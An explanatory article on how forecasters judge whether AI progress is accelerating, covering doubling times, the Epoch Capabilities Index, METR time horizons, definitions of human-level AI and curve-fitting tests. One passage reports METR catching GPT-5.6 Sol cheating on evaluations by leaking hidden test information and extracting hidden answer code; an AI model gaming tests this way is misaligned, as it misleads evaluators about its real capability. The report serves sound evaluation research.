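# Whether AI progress toward human-level intelligence is accelerating, and how forecasters judge its pace

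## What it means for AI progress to accelerate

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) try to judge how fast AI is improving, whether that pace is increasing, and how long it will take to reach human level, which usually means doing nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Their dates for human-level AI range from a few years away to the next century. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about the technology, but a surprising amount comes from people using the same words, especially "accelerating" and "human-level", to mean different things.

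### Level, rate and acceleration

The level of AI capability is what the best systems can do on a given date. The rate of progress is how much that level rises in a year, and acceleration is a rise in the rate. A train moving at a constant 300 kilometres an hour is fast but not accelerating. Likewise, AI progress at a high but constant rate could transform an industry within a few years. In calculus terms, if C(t) is the level at time t, the rate is the first derivative C′(t), and progress accelerates when the second derivative C″(t) is positive.

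One impressive model is therefore weak evidence of acceleration. Comparing it with its predecessor gives a rate of progress, but detecting a change in that rate takes at least three models spread over time, and in practice many more, because test scores are noisy. An upward break in the trend can also take several forms. A new method might raise the level of performance once and leave the rate unchanged. It might raise the rate permanently, or only for a year or two until the method stops producing gains. Or it might start a process in which each improvement speeds up the next, so the rate keeps rising. These possibilities lead to very different futures, but they look much alike on a chart for the first few months.

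### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

Whether C″ is positive depends on the units of C, and AI capability has no natural unit. Take the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

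Here H₀ is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time. With t and d in months, the horizon multiplies by 2^(12/d) over a year, which is 3.3-fold when d is 7 and 8-fold when d is 4. From a start of one hour:

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 10.8 hours | 35 hours | 1.7 |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours | 3 |

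On an ordinary chart, where each step up the axis adds the same number of hours, both rows curve upward more and more steeply. With a 7-month doubling time, the horizon gains 2.3 hours in the first year, 7.5 in the second and about 25 in the third, which is acceleration if progress is measured in hours. On a logarithmic chart, each step up the axis multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log₂H = log₂H₀ + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d. On that scale, progress accelerates only if the doubling time shortens, as in a move from 7 months to 4, so neither row accelerates.

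The size of a speed-up also depends on the scale used to measure it. Shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 4 raises the number of doublings per year 1.75-fold but the yearly growth factor 2.4-fold. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that METR first estimated a doubling time of 7 months, and that models from 2024 and 2025 suggested about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The post describes this as "twice as fast in log space", although the yearly growth factor had tripled.

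If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is superexponential, and the line bends upward even on a logarithmic chart. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted several such curves to the logarithm of the time horizon. One was an exponential, which makes the time horizon in hours an exponential of an exponential. Another was a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at the date t₀. Epoch AI takes the logarithm first because past progress then follows a roughly straight line. This convention is sensible, but it makes the historical trend the baseline, so only departures from that trend count as acceleration.

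Other measures show different trends over much the same years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI computes from a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. It rises by roughly the same amount each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, estimated the gain at 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

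Success rates follow yet another pattern. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers graded AI output on a wide range of labour-market tasks, and the failure rate halved about every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If a system fails 40% of the time today and the halving continues, its failure rate will fall to 20%, then 10%, then 5%. That is a steady decline on a logarithmic scale, but the success rate rises by less each time, from 60% to 80%, 90% and 95%, so someone watching only the success rate would report a slowdown.

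A growth factor on one scale is not a growth factor in ability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a 7-month doubling time for task length to claim that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year" and over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The arithmetic is right for task length, but an eight-hour job does not obviously require eight times the ability of a one-hour job, and the time horizon does not establish that it does.

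The same caution applies to a November report by AP (2026) that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and refers to gains on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. All of these figures are above 1, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that development sped up, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Outsiders cannot easily check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

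### Inputs, capabilities and economic effects

The inputs to AI development are computation, researchers and money. Capabilities are what the resulting systems can do. Economic effects, such as changes in sales, output and employment, follow when people use the systems. Any one of these can speed up without the others.

Computation is the easiest input to measure. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, the computation used to train leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, or grew four- to fivefold each year. That growth was fast, but its rate was constant. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models the ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better methods, so every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. Under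 this model, exponential growth in effective compute produces steady progress, and progress would slow if effective compute grew by only a fixed amount each year.

Making researchers more productive does not speed up AI progress by the same amount. In the spring of 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used an estimate that AI help had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Todd estimated that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on other inputs, especially computation. Cruder measures of productivity exaggerate the speedup more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". *Artificial General Intelligence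 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that AI research needs more automation just to maintain its current pace of progress.

That possibility reveals a difference between two companies' safety rules quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Google DeepMind's threshold compares AI progress with "historical rates". Anthropic's requires "double the rate of progress" expected without a significant AI contribution to the research, and a plausible case that automation is largely responsible. If human-driven progress halved and AI exactly made up the loss, the result would meet Anthropic's test but show no change under Google DeepMind's.

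Sales can speed up for reasons that have little to do with capability. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026, which is acceleration even on a logarithmic scale. However, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the combined growth rate moves towards Anthropic's as Anthropic's share of revenue increases. If one firm starts with sales of 100 and triples them every year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold every year, their combined sales go from 110 to 400, then 1,900, then 12,700. The total grows 3.6-fold, then 4.8-fold, then 6.7-fold, even though each firm's growth rate is constant.

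### How current models learn

Most of the argument concerns large language models, which learn in stages. In pretraining, the developer has a network repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. This produces broad knowledge and fluent language. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the numbers further to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The technique works especially well for mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, are trained with a large amount of this kind of reinforcement learning. They work through a problem at length before answering, and so use more computation on each question.

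Every model that advanced the frontier in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a steeper trend on three of the four measures it examined, all three weighted towards mathematics and programming. It cautions that the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of answering, and written-out reasoning. The timing of an acceleration is therefore not enough to identify which of these changes caused it.

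### What counts as human-level

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers using two definitions. High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. Neither definition excludes physical work, and both concern what is feasible, not what employers have adopted. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, even though the two should arrive at about the same time, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks.

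Other researchers set the bar lower or leave out manual work. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) required machines to beat the median human paid to do the job on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition compares machines with stronger workers than the 2022 one does, but it excludes jobs such as plumbing and surgery. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a four-part definition, which 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls "not great".

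A different approach looks at whom a company could least afford to lose. The AI Futures Project defines an Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its more demanding milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, extends the idea to whole fields with three thresholds:

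- Adequacy: with all the humans gone, the machines still make some progress, however slowly.
- Parity: losing the AIs would slow the field more than losing the humans.
- Supremacy: removing the humans would speed the field up.

Today's farm machines are very useful, since yields would collapse without them, but they have not reached even adequacy, because there would be no harvest without people. AI can reach parity without beating people at everything. An AI company could reach it in research while humans were still better at several important parts of the job, and long before any robot could rewire a house.

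These choices can change forecast dates substantially. Cotra observes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters gave medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for the Automated Coder, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave 2050 for the institute's version of AGI. The dates also depend on who answers. Participants in an earlier forecasting exercise, described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, had a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at *every* cognitive task, a far higher bar than automated coding.

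### The questions in dispute

Epoch AI and METR both find that AI progress has accelerated, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. It is less clear whether progress on messier tasks has sped up as much. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

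The pace of progress might keep rising if AI is now speeding up the research that produces better AI. A contributor to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion, offered a more modest explanation, which is that developers were rapidly scaling reinforcement learning up to the size of pretraining, something they can do only once. In that case, the recent burst would put progress less than a year ahead of the older trend and then end.

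Forecasters also disagree about how much work remains before AI reaches human level. Some expect that scaling and refining existing methods will be enough, while others think it will take new ideas that nobody has had yet. A forecaster who thinks the pace has doubled will predict the same date as one who thinks it hasn't changed, if the first also thinks twice as much work remains.

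## Choosing a measure of capability

To tell whether AI is speeding up, forecasters need a measure that works for both the weak models of several years ago and the strong ones of today. A single benchmark rarely covers that range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0%, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, so it can't separate them either. The ECI addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon does so by including tasks of very different lengths in one suite.

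### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI treats a benchmark much as a chess rating system treats an opponent. Every model has one number for its capability, every benchmark has one number for its difficulty, and the gap between them predicts the score:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so the result is roughly the model's chance of getting a typical question right. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 95% if it is three.

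The formula lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model, A, took only an easy test and a new model, C, took only a hard one, but model B took both. Both tests have a slope of 1, and the easy test has difficulty 0. A scores 50% on the easy test, which puts its capability at 0. B scores 88% on it, which puts its capability at 2. B scores 12% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is two units above B's capability, at 4. C scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 4, four units above A's.

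That answer depends on the slope. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the same scores would place it only one unit above B, and C would be at 3. One overlapping model isn't enough to determine the slope, so Epoch AI needs a lot of overlap. The researchers dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings. A computer then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores. Release dates and training computation play no part in the calculation, so the researchers did not build in the roughly straight line that capabilities follow over time.

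The scores don't determine the size of a unit or the position of zero. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope gives the same predictions, and so does adding 10 to every capability and difficulty. The researchers set the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 gets 1.60, GPT-4.5 gets 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, gets 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Changing these fixed points stretches and shifts the scale but doesn't change the relative sizes of the gaps between models, so it can't create or remove a bend in the trend.

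One number per model is a simplification. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain, and probably too high, because most models still score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat. Epoch AI adds that companies can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks without improving them in general, and that scores vary with how the tester runs the model.

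### How METR measures the time horizon

METR's scale has a more familiar unit, which is time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, combined 66 short software tasks with tasks from two other collections, HCAST and RE-Bench. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the procedure is as follows:

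1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.
2. An AI agent, meaning a model connected to software that lets it use tools, attempts every task six times.
3. Automated checks and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR rescores those runs.
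4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% time horizon.

For a task that takes people time t, the curve is

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂h − log₂t))

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope per doubling of task length. This is the ECI formula again, with log₂h as the model's capability and log₂t as the task's difficulty. However, Epoch AI works out difficulty from the scores of the models themselves, whereas METR gets it from people.

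A model with a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% time horizon of about 24 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than 2 hours. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, that is 120/5, or about 24 minutes. This ratio is typical. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% ones.

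On the same curve, the model would succeed on about 23% of 8-hour tasks, and its 99% time horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

A time horizon of 2 hours refers to how long a task takes people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies from one 2-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from testers who have never seen the project before, as with a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knew the code well would probably finish sooner.

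The human times are less certain than the formula implies. METR treats the average of the successful attempts as exact and ignores the failed ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reanalysed the data to account for both problems. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Including failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is probably longer than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

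### Running out of hard tasks

As models improved, METR needed longer tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. These long tasks matter most for judging today's best models, so the results for those models depend heavily on estimates of how long people would take.

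The update changed the estimates for old models as well as new ones:

| Model | 50% horizon, version 1.0 (minutes) | 50% horizon, version 1.1 (minutes) | Confidence interval, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

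The models were the same, so these differences come from the test. METR attributes most of them to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs, and a smaller part to new testing software. Almost all the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals, but estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for recent models rose, which shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A forecaster could easily mistake a drop of that size for faster AI progress.

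The tasks METR added to its suite kept it hard enough for only a few more weeks. Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, since without failures METR can't tell where a model's success rate drops below 50%. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the newsletter Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", wrote David Rein of METR. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, describes even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

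Statistical choices also began to matter more. In a March note, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. METR also calculated that capping task length at 8 hours would take off another 10% to 15%.

In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, a difference of 2.7 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that range covers almost eleven months of progress.

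METR then relied on less exact judgements. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The results were consistent with the existing trend, but also with a range of higher values. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. In late September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this judgement mainly on a single task, a race to train a small language model, and on information from Anthropic.

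Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. METR (2026) began measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method to get a better result. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's interim submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Counting them as failures may understate what it could have done without cheating, and leaving them out removes evidence from a part of the suite that already has few tasks.

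Kinniment and colleagues' update of 20 November 2026 is METR's latest attempt to raise the limit of what its tasks can measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that METR expects would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The best models can still fail at longer tasks, but paying several experts to spend weeks on each one is expensive, so METR will probably have to rely on estimated times even more than before.

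### The objection that capability has no unit

Even with an unlimited supply of long tasks, whether progress is accelerating would still depend on the scale, as it does with hours and doublings. It isn't clear on which scale equal steps would be equal gains in capability. Squaring yearly scores of 1, 2 and 3 gives 1, 4 and 9, which turns steady progress into acceleration without changing the models' ranking. Test results are much better evidence of how models rank than of how far apart they are in capability.

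The spacing of the ECI comes from the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 88% is a gain of two units, and so is going from 88% to 98%. If Epoch AI used the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution instead, the second gain would be about a fifth smaller than the first. Switching to another reasonable curve probably changes the overall picture very little. A more worrying assumption is that the curves for different benchmarks differ only in difficulty and slope, because the gaps between old and new models depend on joining all those curves correctly.

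Time horizons measure AI capability by how long tasks take people, which may not match how hard those tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By METR's estimates, the longest time horizon rose from 3.6 minutes in late 2023 (GPT-4) to an hour in early 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), so the best models crossed the easy stretch just when progress seemed to speed up.

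Both measures could also contain the same distortion. *METR Time Horizons* used the ECI, which had steepened at about the same time, as a "sanity check" on METR's faster trend, but the agreement between the two measures is less reassuring if both could be wrong for the same reason. Reasoning models arrived in 2024 along with many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which those models are good at. If the new benchmarks separate models more sharply than the old ones did, steady progress could appear to speed up when measured on them.

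METR's suite similarly joins short tasks that consist of a single action to long tasks that require many. If a task has 20 steps and all of them have to go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. An improvement that barely changes results on short tasks can therefore greatly raise the success rate on long ones.

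Nobody has shown that this accounts for the whole change in 2024. One of several good replies is that the ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark. A sharper benchmark gets a steeper slope, which should cancel its effect on the models' estimated capabilities as long as the logistic curve fits. METR's formula has no such correction for individual tasks, so the time horizon is more exposed to this problem than the ECI.

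The tests were also different, since Epoch AI did not include METR's tasks when it launched the index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a line from ECI capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models that had both, and checks it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks, which means that capability accounted for about 85% of the variation. This is good evidence that the measures track something in common, but they could still share a distortion, because test designers all choose tests with the same models in mind.

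Defenders can also point to the parts of the scale that are reliable. Fithian found that, outside the flat stretch, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Doublings beyond half an hour are therefore roughly comparable, and the best models have been in that range since early 2025. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, even when the horizons changed a great deal, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change it, however. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

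Even if the time horizon doesn't measure "capability", a defender could say that the length of the tasks AI can do matters in its own right. That seems partly right, since employers pay for labour by the hour. But METR acknowledges that the tasks in its suite are less messy than real work, and its agents did much worse when people judged the quality of the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

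The gap may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares time horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures from OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI. Naam calculates that, for the same models at 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, Naam's method gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

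These ratios probably overstate METR's error. Other people extrapolated the horizons from the ECI, well past the point where METR considers its own suite reliable, and staff at AI companies sometimes give models impossible tasks. A constant gap would delay milestones without changing the slope of the trend. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 33 delays any given milestone by about 20 months. Naam argues, however, that the gap is growing, which would make the slope wrong too.

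The case for acceleration is therefore stronger when the acceleration appears on measures with different tasks and formulas. Epoch AI looks for it in four such measures. Pretraining loss, which requires neither a benchmark nor a logistic curve, offers another check.

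## Testing whether the trend has bent

A few strong releases close together can make a chart of AI progress seem to bend upwards even when the underlying rate is steady. To test for a real change, forecasters fit several curves to the data, some straight and some bending, and compare them. A flexible curve can fit past data closely by following the noise as well as the trend, so in April 2026 Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted models left out of the fit.

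### Eight curves and four measures

The researchers ran the test on four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon. They built the other two with the same kind of logistic formula. One combines several mathematics benchmarks, and the other uses results from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. The eight curves ranged from steady progress to infinite capability at a fixed date:

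| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | The rate is constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and all others | One jump and one change of rate |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | At most one change of rate, with no jump |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate rises, but more and more slowly |
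| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | The rate keeps rising, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The rate grows by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Capability becomes infinite at t₀ |

Here y is the score and t is the number of years since the first model in the data.

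For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions missed the later ones. They then added the next model to the fitting data and repeated the process until the data ran out. They measured error as the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared miss. Misses of 1, 2 and 5 points average 2.7 but have a root-mean-square error of 3.2, because squaring gives large misses extra weight. Before comparing the curves, the researchers chose to rank them on predictions up to six months ahead, which is far enough to count as forecasting but short enough to leave data to test against.

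With so few models, a single unusual one could determine which curve ranked first. The researchers therefore dropped observations one at a time, or in blocks of 10% when they used daily data, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the original top curve in at least 5% of these trials joined a set of "best-performing" curves. They also prepared the data in four ways, including one version with only models that set a new record and another with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions held in all four.

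Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions for the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index taken together. The line for reasoning models started above the older trend and rose two to three times as steeply. A single straight line gave the best predictions for WeirdML V2.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the exception. One is that WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts and no external tools, and developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. That would mean the acceleration is narrow. The other is that the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little chance of finding a bend even if there was one. In that case, the WeirdML V2 result would be very weak evidence either way.

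The researchers also chose to separate reasoning models from other models after everyone knew that reasoning models had done well. In June 2024, nobody fitting curves to the ECI would have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, which OpenAI first released that September. The result is therefore good evidence that progress sped up around that time, but weaker evidence that this method would have predicted the speed-up or would predict the next one.

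### The 2024 breakpoint

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI compared only two options for the ECI, a single line and two lines that meet. The data covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 had set a new record. Epoch AI tested 5,000 possible dates for the bend and chose 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

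Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the researchers used two standard scores, AIC and BIC, that penalise a model for extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The two-line model scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, against 48.8 and 50.4 for the one-line model, which corresponds to odds of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 in favour of two lines. When they resampled the data 2,000 times, the two-line model scored better in 90% of the samples on AIC and about 80% on BIC. This is decent evidence, though probably a little weaker than it looks, because searching 5,000 dates gives the model many chances to fit noise and the penalties count the date as one ordinary parameter.

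The size and date of the change are much less certain than its existence. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. The date interval ends before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. This may be because the two fitted lines have to meet, so they can't show a sudden jump. If scores jump and then rise faster, the second line has to start early to reach the higher scores. With slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, a jump of 3 points in September would move the apparent bend back by 3/7.2 of a year, or five months, to April.

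METR's doubling time also shortened, from about seven months for the whole period since 2019 to 131 days for models released since 2023. After METR added Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on 20 February 2026, the estimate for the period since 2023 was 122.6 days, with an interval of 99.6 to 149.1 days, according to the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*. The March correction to recent horizons probably lengthens this slightly, because a 20% cut is only a third of a doubling and the best horizon had doubled more than seven times since GPT-4.

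The interval for the shorter period lies entirely below METR's original interval for the longer one, 162 to 223 days. However, METR calculates its intervals by resampling the tasks and the runs, so they show how much the doubling time might change with different tasks, but not with a different start date or curve.

### Why several curves fit almost equally well

On each of the three measures that sped up, several bending curves predicted nearly as well as the best one, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The curves differ by less than the uncertainty in the scores. For instance, a quadratic can stay within two points of the two ECI lines from December 2021 to December 2025. The uncertainty interval is seven points wide for Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in those data, and 18 points wide for GPT-4.

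The quadratic forecast then rises above the linear one, by about 8 points in December 2027 and about 40 points in December 2030, which is twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. By 2030 the quadratic is also rising by 30 points a year, compared with 15.5 for the line. A six-month prediction test barely distinguishes the two curves, but anyone forecasting human-level AI has to choose between them.

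The time horizon has the same problem. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four curves fitted METR's data about equally well. The straight line, which represents exponential growth in hours, gave a doubling time of 4.3 months and reached a one-month horizon in September 2028. The quadratic reached it in November 2027. The gap grew to two and a half years for a 125-year horizon, which the quadratic reached in December 2029 and the straight line in July 2032. Another of the four curves levelled off and almost never reached either horizon. The analyst also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a particular date, but the data barely changed the initial assumption about that date.

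Those comparisons used only models from METR's newer suite. When the analyst added the older results, a kink appeared just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none of the smooth curves fit it well. This somewhat favors a fairly sudden change over a gradual one.

The data can also be fitted to show a slowdown. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data on 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

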